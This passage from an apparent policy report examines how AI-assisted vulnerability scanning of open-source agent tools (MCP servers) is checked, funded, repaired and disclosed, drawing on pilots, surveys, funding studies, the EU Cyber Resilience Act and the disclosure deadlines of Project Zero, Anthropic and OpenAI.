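In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro scanned MCP servers without the reproduction step. Their first pass used an AI agent running on Google's Gemini and produced 17,558 findings in about 19,000 repositories. In a second pass, they asked the same model to be more critical, which left just over 15,000. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent running on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 93.

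The same model removed only about 15% of its own findings when asked to be critical, while a different model removed 81%. The prompts also differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to use a different model for the second check. Even after that check, four out of five findings were wrong. In 56% of the 438, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it flagged database injection in tools meant to let the user change the database. The researchers had also told the agent not to report missing logins, but it still reported them in 17% of cases.

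The second model still cut the number of findings reviewers had to check for each real flaw from about 25 to 4.7. At half an hour per check and $75 an hour, the cost per confirmed flaw falls from about $920 to $177. These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw, within a range of 600 to 1,650. They multiplied 19,000 repositories by the 4.1% confirmation rate (93 of 2,287), but that rate is the share of findings that were real, not the share of repositories with a flaw. Applying it to the 15,000 findings left after the second pass gives about 610 flaws, spread over fewer than 610 repositories, because the 93 confirmed flaws came from only 68. If the Claude agent wrongly discarded 40% of the real flaws, the total would be about 1,000 flaws, but nobody checked how many real flaws it discarded.

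Trend Micro sells security products, and the article recommends firewalls and intrusion prevention, so the company has a reason to make the problem look large. However, it went against that interest by rejecting most of the scanner's reports after checking them by hand. The article's evidence linking AI-written code to flaws is weaker. Signs of AI authorship, such as emoji and heavy error handling, appeared in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories, compared with an estimated 20% or more overall. Yet recorded activity by AI coding bots was lower in the vulnerable repositories (3%) than in all repositories (8.3%). A programme shouldn't use either measure to choose what to scan.

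### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot that turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft security model did the first scan and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

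By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws but had released only 14 of the fixes. The same scanning system did similarly well on the Linux kernel, where 59 reports led to 38 merged fixes (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

The researchers spent about two days on each project. If one person did the work, the six projects took 96 hours, or about $130 of review per fixed flaw at $75 an hour. If all seven researchers worked both days on each project, the figure is about $920. Both figures leave out the cost of the scanning and of GitHub's work, but they are far below the $6,592 per fix or tool in OSTIF's audits. An audit also provides a model of likely attacks and tests that keep running afterwards.

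The projects were not typical of agent tools. All six had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and their software is downloaded over 20 billion times a month, so someone was available to respond. A maintainer of one of them, the networking library Netty, said the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time for repairs rather than finding flaws. The fix rate for hobby servers would surely be lower.

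One of the six was FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. A flaw in a framework can affect every server built on it, and one fix can protect them all once their developers upgrade. A programme that can fund only a few careful scans should probably start with frameworks and the example code that people copy.

### Sending reports without review

Human checking limits how many flaws a scan can deliver. Anthropic has used its models to search open-source software, and its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic (2026)) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them real, leaving about 31,600 unreviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports roughly 6,000 reviews in six months. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take more than two and a half years, even if no new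 candidates arrived.

VulnCheck, a security vendor, found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Because of the delay, the reviews of those flaws were wasted, and an attacker with a similar model could have found the same flaws in the meantime.

In October 2026, Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that emails findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that nobody at Anthropic checks the reports first. Maintainers can describe which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the service. The usual 90-day deadline does not apply to unchecked findings, but it may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw.

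Professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but already known, and one wrong. The curl team, by contrast, confirmed only 5 of the 45 suspected vulnerabilities it received. The testers looked only at highly rated findings and used Anthropic's criteria, while curl's maintainers used their own, stricter definition of a vulnerability. The severity ratings are also unreliable. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 13 of 27 findings from one Anthropic model had an overstated severity.

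Hardly any agent tool would qualify for the service, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits to established projects that matter to infrastructure. The service usually excludes new projects and forks, and it is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A hobbyist who maintains a mail server on weekends instead needs fewer reports, each already verified and with a patch attached.

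| Design | Check before the maintainer sees a report | Output | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | AI checks, then seven researchers | 99 reports to 6 projects | 55 fixed, 14 released |
| Anthropic's disclosures | Outside firms for 1,862 reports, no independent check for 3,225 | 5,087 reports to 680 projects | 629 patched |
| Athena coalition | Removes duplicates and groups reports | Over 20,000 findings in 500 projects | Over 2,000 patches written |

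Comparing the pilot's 56% fix rate with Anthropic's 12% is not a fair test of human review. Anthropic wrote to over a hundred times as many projects, and many of its reports were recent. Microsoft's researchers also supplied a worked-out fix each time, which may matter as much as the review.

### Clearing houses

When many organisations scan the same code, maintainers receive several reports of the same flaw. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that the Linux kernel's private security list became almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70.

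Industry groups formed several coalitions in mid-2026 to deal with this. Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, has about two dozen member companies and acts as a clearing house for vulnerability reports. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), it merges duplicates, sends reports in batches, and builds hardened versions of affected projects before the flaws become public. It has written 2,000 patches, about one for every ten findings, but maintainers may not have accepted all of them. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced soon afterwards, provides a standard disclosure process and a shared incident response team to help projects handle reports.

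A registry of agent tools could run its own small clearing house, with an advantage over Athena because so many servers share code. If a scan finds a flaw in an example server that people have copied thousands of times, the registry can search for the copies and treat them as one finding. Reviewers then do the difficult work only once, and the registry can send each owner the same patch.

### How long a result stays good

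How soon a tool needs another review depends on how quickly its listing changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly listings change by replaying 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that period.

On a typical day, 1.47% of listings changed in some way, and 11.9% changed at least once within 30 days. Compounding the daily rate would give 36%, which is too high because the same servers tended to change repeatedly. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed. Only 3.3% of servers had their descriptions rewritten within 30 days.

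That pattern suggests re-checking the servers that change most. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their past changes and re-checking the top 5%. The re-checks caught about 20% of the servers that later rewrote their descriptions, or about 10% if the count includes servers that joined the registry after the ranking.

The ranking has some predictive value. Servers that had rewritten their descriptions in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of doing so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only 5% of servers had ever rewritten one, so the ranking is almost arbitrary below the top 5%. It also can't include servers created after it is made, which account for about half of all servers that rewrite their descriptions.

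Bharti recommends two controls instead:

- **Re-check on change.** The reviewer stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text, with each result. When the fingerprint of the current text differs, the old result no longer counts and the tool goes back for review. In the official registry, this meant about 39 description checks a day.
- **Sweep everything on a schedule.** A full pass over 19,000 servers takes about 2,700 checks a day if it runs weekly, or 630 if it runs monthly. It catches new arrivals and anything the first control missed.

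The scanner Bharti operates shows why the fingerprint matters. Of its 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. It now issues no verdicts from a copy more than 24 hours old.

Like Kraishan's version histories, Bharti's data cover only the registry's own text, where descriptions can't exceed 100 characters. An audit programme therefore also needs fingerprints of the published package, the list of tools the running server returns, and the address of any remote service. These fingerprints will still miss code changes that leave a remote server's tool list unchanged, so remote servers also need repeated live tests.

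For a programme that covers 500 tools, scanning costs a modest $3,600 or so a month. At 1.47% a day, about 7 listings change daily, or 220 a month, and a $5 scan of each comes to $1,100. A monthly sweep of all 500 adds $2,500. People need to review only changes that affect file access, commands, network connections or credentials, and they can read the changed lines instead of the whole tool. An expensive audit is best left until a tool changes less often. In one group of new servers that Bharti followed, the rate of change fell by about two-thirds between the first week and the tenth.

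Unchanged code needs new scans too, because scanners improve. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities, AI models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. A server that passed a scan in early 2025 and has not changed since may still contain flaws that a current model would find.

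## Pay for repairs and maintenance

Scans and audits give a programme a list of confirmed flaws, but many agent tools have a single unpaid author to fix them. A funder can pay that author for some of their time or pay somebody else to do the work. The choice depends on how much time authors have and whether payment would get them to spend it on security.

### How much time maintainers have

Tidelift, which sells businesses a subscription and pays maintainers out of the proceeds, surveyed more than 400 open-source maintainers in mid-2024. It published the main result as *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. According to *survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, 44% of respondents were unpaid but would have liked to be paid, and 16% were unpaid and did not want to be paid. A programme that offers money should therefore expect about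 a quarter of unpaid maintainers to turn it down.

Unpaid maintainers also have little time. DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* reports that 78% of them work on their projects for ten hours a week or less, while 82% of professional maintainers work more than twenty. Maintainers spent about 11% of their time on security in 2024, up from 4% in 2021. At that rate, a maintainer with ten hours a week would have a little over one hour for security. If assessing a report takes 3 hours and writing the patch and advisory takes 5, one valid report would use up about seven weeks of that time.

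Money is rarely the main reason people maintain open source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* draws on two surveys in which respondents ranked learning, creative work and making an impact above pay. In the Tidelift survey, 59% of respondents had considered quitting. Few people start an open source project to write security advisories, so a programme that writes them for maintainers may do more good than one that pays maintainers to write them.

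Paid maintainers are 55% more likely than unpaid ones to adopt critical security and maintenance practices, according to a Tidelift survey reported in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. Pay may explain only part of this correlation, because companies tend to hire the maintainers of projects that are already well run. Tidelift, which has an obvious interest in the result, also pays maintainers to follow such practices, and 19% of respondents had income from it.

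### Whether money changes the work

Small donations seem to have little effect on development. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) studied GitHub Sponsors, through which people and companies send money to developers. It found that commits (saved changes to code) rose briefly after a developer opened a sponsorship account or gained a sponsor, and that discussion fell slightly after the first sponsor. The developer's earlier activity explained more than 80% of the variation. Developers may also look for sponsors just as they begin a busy period, so the money may not have caused even the short-term rise. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reviews other studies and likewise finds that donations don't consistently lead to more development.

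The best attempt to isolate any effect of funding involves much larger sums. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has put €39 million into more than 110 projects since 2022, an average of about €350,000 each, according to *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026). *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), by the same author, who works for the agency that runs the fund, compared 12 funded repositories with 62 unfunded ones that had similar numbers of users and dependent packages. It used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the money, based on the unfunded repositories and each funded repository's own history.

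| Quarterly activity | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged code changes | +175% | 0.040 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed code changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The funded projects did more work, but existing contributors did the extra work. The fall in releases in the last row is troubling because a repair reaches users only through a release. The estimate is just short of statistical significance, and the model fitted past releases badly, so the fall may not be real. Still, nothing here suggests that funded projects released more often.

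The 12 repositories also belong to only four projects: curl, Fortran, RubyGems and Python's package store. Each had a different contract. Curl's paid for work on 122 known bugs, while Fortran's paid for modernising the compiler and package manager. Projects that the fund shortlisted and then turned down would have been a better comparison group, but they had not agreed to the use of their data. The study did not count vulnerabilities.

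One lesson from the table is that a programme for agent tools should pay for released fixes. Payments can easily increase activity, but that activity may not help users.

### What an accepted fix costs

Finding a flaw is now often the cheapest part of getting it fixed. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, add up four costs: generating suspected flaws (G), checking them (V), preparing a patch with its tests and explanation (R), and the maintainer's work to review and ship it (T). The cost of each accepted fix is then:

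(G + V + R + T) / number of confirmed flaws

Suppose a scan costs $500 and produces 100 suspected flaws, of which 20 are real. Checking each suspected flaw takes half an hour, preparing each patch takes four hours, and the maintainer needs one hour to review and release it. At $75 an hour for labor, the total is $11,750, or about $590 per fix. A free scan would save only $25 per fix.

The formula assumes that maintainers accept a fix for every confirmed flaw. If only 4 of the 20 respond, the programme spends $10,550 on four fixes, or about $2,640 each. Contacting the maintainers first, and scanning only the tools of those who answer, brings the cost per fix back to about $590, plus the time spent writing emails.

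Pesoli and colleagues propose that open-source programmes measure accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. In one example, a maintainer completes one fix every five hours when she writes the patches herself, and five in the same time when someone else prepares them.

### Short grants with training

GitHub started its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024. Each project gets $10,000, and its maintainers take part in a three-week programme of training, mentoring and work on their own code. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* puts the payment at about $500 an hour, which implies about 20 hours of work. Several maintainers said a longer programme would have been too much.

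The third session included 67 projects and 98 maintainers and paid out $670,000, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*. By the end, 99% of the projects had turned on GitHub's core security features. Despite the title, only ten of the 67 are in the group for data science and AI. The others include jQuery, Selenium and the Thunderbird mail app for Android.

Across all three sessions, 138 projects received $1.38 million and issued 191 new CVEs, or one for every $7,200. They also found and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. In the first two sessions, 71 projects fixed over 1,100 problems flagged by CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, at about $650 each. A CodeQL flag is not a confirmed vulnerability. GitHub also had no comparison group, and some of these projects would have published CVEs anyway. As Domenech Burin points out, a rise in CVEs can also mean that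 a project has become better at finding and disclosing flaws.

The fund suits projects whose maintainers will apply and then set aside three weeks. GitHub announced in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* that the fourth session added $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud. Those credits are of little use to a maintainer whose mail server runs on users' own laptops.

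### Engineers who serve a whole ecosystem

Alpha-Omega, a security initiative within the Linux Foundation, pays for engineers who work across many projects at once. Its *SEIRs* describes 26 Security Engineers in Residence in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. They check suspected flaws, help write fixes and coordinate releases. The programme began in May 2026 with six-month contracts, which it has renewed for another six months.

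Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or remediate about 7,300 findings in a six-month period. The average for each engineer is:

7,300 ÷ (26 × 6) ≈ 47 a month

This number is a weak basis for planning because Alpha-Omega extrapolated it from surveys that each covered two weeks, and nobody has audited it. It also combines three kinds of work, so a report that an engineer reads and rejects may count the same as a released patch.

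An engineer who handles 47 findings in a 160-hour month has about 3.4 hours for each, close to the 3 hours assumed earlier for triage alone. An engineer who spent the full 8 hours on each flaw, from triage to advisory, would finish 20 a month. Some of the 26 work part-time, so a full-time engineer might handle somewhat more than 47.

Drupal is free software for building websites, and a volunteer team handles its security. The team's Alpha-Omega grant pays for part-time work by a fixer, two reviewers and someone who looks after the website and its package system. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that fixers cannot approve their own patches, so one full-time engineer would have produced work faster than the volunteers could review it. In six weeks the team resolved ten security issues, about seven a month for the whole group, while working through hundreds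 of incoming requests.

Drupal published 256 advisories from June to October 2026, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (Farriss, 2026) reports 106 in October alone. The number rose mostly because vulnerabilities became easier to find, so the increase can't show how much the grant achieved. But Drupal kept processing advisories under a workload that might have stopped it without the grant.

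Work then piled up at the release stage. Even before the surge, one security release in November 2025 needed 39 sets of code changes and came out after its scheduled window, according to *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026). From 2027, Drupal will support each minor version with security fixes for 8 months instead of 12. *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026) reports that this should cut the work of adapting fixes to older versions by about 30%. Drupal's notice, *Security support for Drupal core minor versions reduced to 8 months* (2026), attributes the change to the large number of reports and the security team's current funding. The grant allowed repairs to continue, but site owners will have to upgrade sooner to receive them.

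**Erlang.** The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation looks after a much smaller community of programming languages. With the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff, it published one CVE in January 2026 and 80 in August, according to its *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026). Its engineers scanned the core software and 100 of the 1,000 most-used packages. About a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, a third ordinary bugs and a third dead ends. Nearly half of the scanned projects had at least one vulnerability.

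The foundation checks proposed fixes and sometimes writes them, which an agent-tool programme would also need to do. Its grant lasts only a few months, and it has asked its community to take over the cost. The maintainer of Cowboy, a widely used Erlang web server, complains in Nine Nines' *Security strategy in the age of AI* that the foundation published CVEs as soon as he uploaded his fixes for testing. A resident team should agree on release timing with each maintainer before it starts.

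### Grants and rewards for patches

In March 2026, seven AI and cloud companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million for open-source security. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money. If an engineer costs $75 an hour, or $144,000 a year, the whole sum would pay for 26 engineers for a little over three years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

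Larger grants often go to new features. France's €32 million grant to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, initially favoured innovation over maintenance, although it later helped the project's stability. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) cites this case and relays advice to fund general upkeep alongside security. Maintainers who lack time for ordinary releases will also struggle to publish security fixes.

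A patch reward pays for each completed repair. Paying whoever writes the patch would mostly give maintainers more patches to review, because AI has made patches easy to produce. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), and the Athena coalition has since written over 2,000.

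The programme should instead pay the maintainer to review a patch and ship it. It could offer $75 for the hour of review and another $75 once the fixed version is the one users install. A maintainer who prefers to write the patch herself could receive $375 for five hours of work. The bounty's rules against planted flaws should apply to these payments too.

### Tools with one author, or none

All of these schemes depend on having someone to work with. Language foundations host Alpha-Omega's engineers, and maintainers usually answer them. Individual agent tool servers have no equivalent foundation, although the Linux Foundation has housed the MCP project itself since December 2025 and could host resident engineers for it.

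Funders also tend to choose projects by how many other packages depend on them. The comparison group for the Sovereign Tech Fund used that measure, and some pooled funds divide donations in a similar way. MCP servers have almost no dependent packages because people install them directly, so an MCP server for email with 20,000 users could look less important than a small text-formatting library. A funder who wants to reach agent tools needs to count users and permissions, as the coverage rule does.

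Direct repair would be fairly cheap. Kraishan's corrected rate implies that about 1,100 servers have a high-severity flaw in the code that the scanner could reach. At 8 hours each, resident engineers could triage and fix them all in 8,800 hours, which would cost $660,000 at $75 an hour. That is roughly what GitHub paid to 67 projects. The true cost could be lower because most of these servers only need a login added, or higher because the scanner missed some flaws. The harder problem is that an engineer cannot release a fix for a tool whose owner has disappeared.

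**Adoption by a foundation.** A foundation can take over an abandoned tool, along with its name and the right to publish new versions. This is safer than handing the tool to the first volunteer. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of the program's overstretched maintainer. An open call for new owners of abandoned agent tools would make the same kind of attack much easier.

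Adoption is worthwhile only for tools with enough users. Suppose upkeep takes 4 hours a month, or $3,600 a year, and each user would need half an hour, worth $25, to switch to another tool. Three years of upkeep would cost $10,800, which is more than all users' combined switching cost unless the tool has over 432 users. The threshold is lower if no good substitute exists, or if many users would ignore the notice and keep running the old version.

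**Shared safe libraries.** When hundreds of authors independently make the same mistake, it usually has a common source. The missing logins described earlier are an example, so a funder could pay to make the libraries that authors build on require a login by default. This would help new servers, which matter as much as old ones because the official MCP registry is growing so fast. It would help an existing server only if its author upgrades, so it would not help abandoned servers.

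Some tools are best withdrawn. The Drupal security team marked 16 add-on projects unsupported for security reasons between June and August 2026 and told sites to uninstall them, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Marks 16 Contributed Projects Unsupported in Ten Weeks* (2026). The last three had 1, 8 and 24 reported uses, none of which would justify adoption under the rule above. Someone with the right permissions can still offer to take over a project and fix it in private with the security team.

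Retiring tools also costs money, because somebody has to find the inactive ones and check who still uses them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paid for this kind of work at the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after JavaScript projects. The contract included an inventory to help move inactive projects to a retired status called Emeritus.

### Who should pay

Among private companies, the makers of AI assistants have the strongest reason to pay, because there are few of them and each has many customers. None of the fifty firms in the first section would pay for the $20,000 repair on its own. If twenty of them use the same assistant, the flaw costs those twenty a total of $40,000 a year. The repair pays for itself within a year if the assistant's maker loses half that amount, for example through cancelled contracts and support calls.

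These companies are also the only ones that know which tools their customers' agents call. Each could contribute in proportion to its share of tool calls. But a company might favour tools that work best with its own assistant, or spend the money on its own scanning service. An independent body should therefore choose the tools, much as Alpha-Omega and its partner do with the $12.5 million. A one-off gift is a poor basis for maintenance, though, and the Drupal and Erlang teams have both asked for lasting funds.

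Registries have little money. A listing fee of $50 a year on all 21,643 servers would raise about $1.1 million if every publisher paid, but hobbyists would move to a free index and take the riskiest tools with them. Registries can contribute install data and the power to replace or withdraw a listing, and they could charge companies that publish commercial servers.

The firms that use the tools benefit directly, but they seldom pay. Only 5% of maintainers in the Tidelift survey received direct payments or donations from other companies. Help from foundations is uneven. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies heavily on volunteers, took in $2.4 million.

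Governments can pay for work that benefits everyone without needing a commercial reason, but their contracts are usually too large for a hobby project. The Sovereign Tech Fund's contracts start at €50,000, roughly a year's upkeep for fifteen small tools, so somebody would have to bundle them into one contract. Public money suits the shared libraries better, because one contract can protect thousands of servers.

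### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union has also made some companies legally responsible for repairs. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Under the adopted text, the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer is a company that puts such a product on the market under its own name, even for free. It has to:

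- assess the product's security risks, design the product to limit them and ship it with secure default settings;
- fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years;
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

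The Act also applies to open-source components inside a product, which the manufacturer must choose with care. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the flaw in its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. Fines for serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use. Its duties are lighter. It must have a written security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. The Act exempts stewards from fines.

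Most people who write agent tools fall outside the Act, because a hobbyist who shares code without a business purpose is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. Hosting other people's software doesn't make a registry a manufacturer either. A company that gives away an MCP server to attract customers to its paid service probably does count as one. The maker of an AI assistant that ships with built-in servers probably does too, and then has to deal with flaws in those servers. If the user installs the server herself, the assistant's maker probably has no duty to repair it. A company could therefore reduce its obligations by bundling fewer tools and leaving users to find their own in a catalogue.

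The Act doesn't oblige a manufacturer to pay the maintainer of a component. It could even add to the maintainer's work, since fifty firms that use the same server may each report the same flaw to her. A foundation can earn income by doing the compliance work once for everyone. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *EEF Security Update* (2025) describes preparing for the Act in ways that reduce the burden on manufacturers, with the company Herrmann Ultraschall as lead sponsor. A body that adopts agent tools could offer firms the same service and spend the fees on repairs.

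## Disclose vulnerabilities, including when nobody answers

Paying for repairs helps only if the person who can fix a flaw learns about it before attackers do. Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to do this, but many agent tools have no contact for reports, and AI now helps attackers find the same flaw while the maintainer is still fixing it.

### From the private report to the public advisory

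Someone who finds a flaw first needs to know where to report it. A well-run project has a security policy file or turns on GitHub's private reporting feature, which sends the report to the repository's administrators. When private reporting was unavailable, Padilla notified authors through a public issue, which alerts anyone watching the repository that a flaw may exist. An issue that asks for a private address and gives no details is safer. Flaws in remote servers are harder to report because the person who put a server online may not be its author. Padilla also notes that a server may go offline before the message arrives and reappear at a new address with the same flaw.

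A finder who reports privately gives up immediate publicity. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) draws on his years leading security for the Go language to describe the traditional bargain. Finders supplied insight and kept quiet, and in return maintainers owed them quick replies and credit.

The finder's main risk during the wait is that someone else publishes first. Anthropic deals with this by publishing a hash of each finding, which doesn't reveal the contents. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when the text is later released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. The hash proves that the finding existed when outsiders first saw the hash, but not on any earlier date the finder records. A bounty programme could offer its finders the same service at almost no cost.

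Next, the maintainer decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* says that Lodash, a JavaScript library, closes about 95% of its reports, many of which include a demonstration that runs. Maintainers can legitimately reject a report, but they should give a reason, since a finder who hears nothing can't tell a rejection from an abandoned inbox. Deadlines normally run from the date of the report, so a maintainer who takes two weeks to reply has two fewer weeks to fix the vulnerability.

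GitHub lets the maintainer build the fix in a temporary private copy of the project, but automated tests don't run there. A maintainer who relies on those tests has to check by hand, under time pressure, that the patch breaks nothing. A programme can help by running the finder's reproduction script before and after the change. GitHub deletes the private copy and all its review comments when the maintainer publishes the advisory, so anything worth keeping has to be saved first.

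The advisory may also need a CVE number from one of the organisations authorised to assign them. The OpenJS Foundation's team published three CVEs last year and almost 150 so far this year. The foundation stopped this work from 17 September to 6 October to protect its volunteers from burnout (OpenJS Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega cites a worldwide count of 88,601 CVEs by 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. A programme should expect delays at this step and request the number as soon as triage confirms the flaw.

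Publishing a vulnerability gives the finder credit and lets users know they should upgrade. The maintainer gains little beyond a reputation for honesty, and publishing harms users who don't upgrade, because attackers read advisories too.

### What a deadline does to maintainers and users

A deadline works by threatening publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a software vendor that chooses when to release a patch. The vendor usually patches later than would be best for society, because users bear part of the harm from the delay. The public body therefore does best by setting a shorter period than the vendor would like. Giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

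The main empirical support for disclosure is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. For example, a vendor with a 5% chance of patching in any week would have about a 12.5% chance after disclosure, and its chance of patching within four weeks would rise from about 19% to 41%.

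That result is encouraging, but it comes from an earlier period and mostly from organisations that could lose customers. An unpaid author who gets bad publicity for a free mail server can abandon it. The study also measured the effect of publication, so it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of threatening to publish.

Publication also has a downside for users. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks on decoy computers and found that they spiked when a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, then declined. A patch shows attackers where to look, so even a perfect disclosure puts users who are slow to upgrade at risk.

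### How long finders now wait

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in other companies' software, did much to make 90-day disclosure deadlines the norm. Since 2021, the team had given vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would drop the extra 30 days immediately and then shorten the deadline in two steps. Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days later.

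| Organisation | When it publishes an unfixed flaw | When it publishes details of a fixed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | On the same day as an unfixed one |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, 45 otherwise | 30 days after the patch |
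| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | Usually with the maintainer's consent |
| Padilla | 90 days | After the maintainer responds or the 90 days end |

The two 30-day policies differ when a maintainer patches on day 25. Project Zero would publish on day 30, leaving users five days to upgrade, while Anthropic would usually hold the technical details until day 55. Anthropic's rule therefore rewards the maintainer for patching in time. Project Zero argues that the extra secrecy is an illusion because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

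Project Zero has also removed nearly all of its exceptions. It now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and arguing with each vendor about whether a bug was fixed took too long. It ignores severity because that affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not the chance that attackers find it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves the company more discretion. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view of severity. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline falls to seven days. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports.

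Discretion can weaken a deadline, though, because maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequences will learn to ignore them. About three weeks after Anthropic opened its public dashboard, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it has not published some serious flaws that are past the deadline, and it gives their maintainers another 30 days.

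OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publication. OpenAI normally waits for the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without it if the maintainer is unreachable or fails to act with reasonable care, or if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. This is gentle on volunteers, but it puts little pressure on them because they can't tell when OpenAI will publish.

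AI companies also give themselves more time than they give others. One version of Anthropic's bounty rules on HackerOne asks outside researchers to keep a flaw secret until Anthropic gives written permission to publish. Anthropic took 93 days to patch the Filesystem server, about three times as long as it will allow others for a serious flaw from January.

### Whether 90 days is still right

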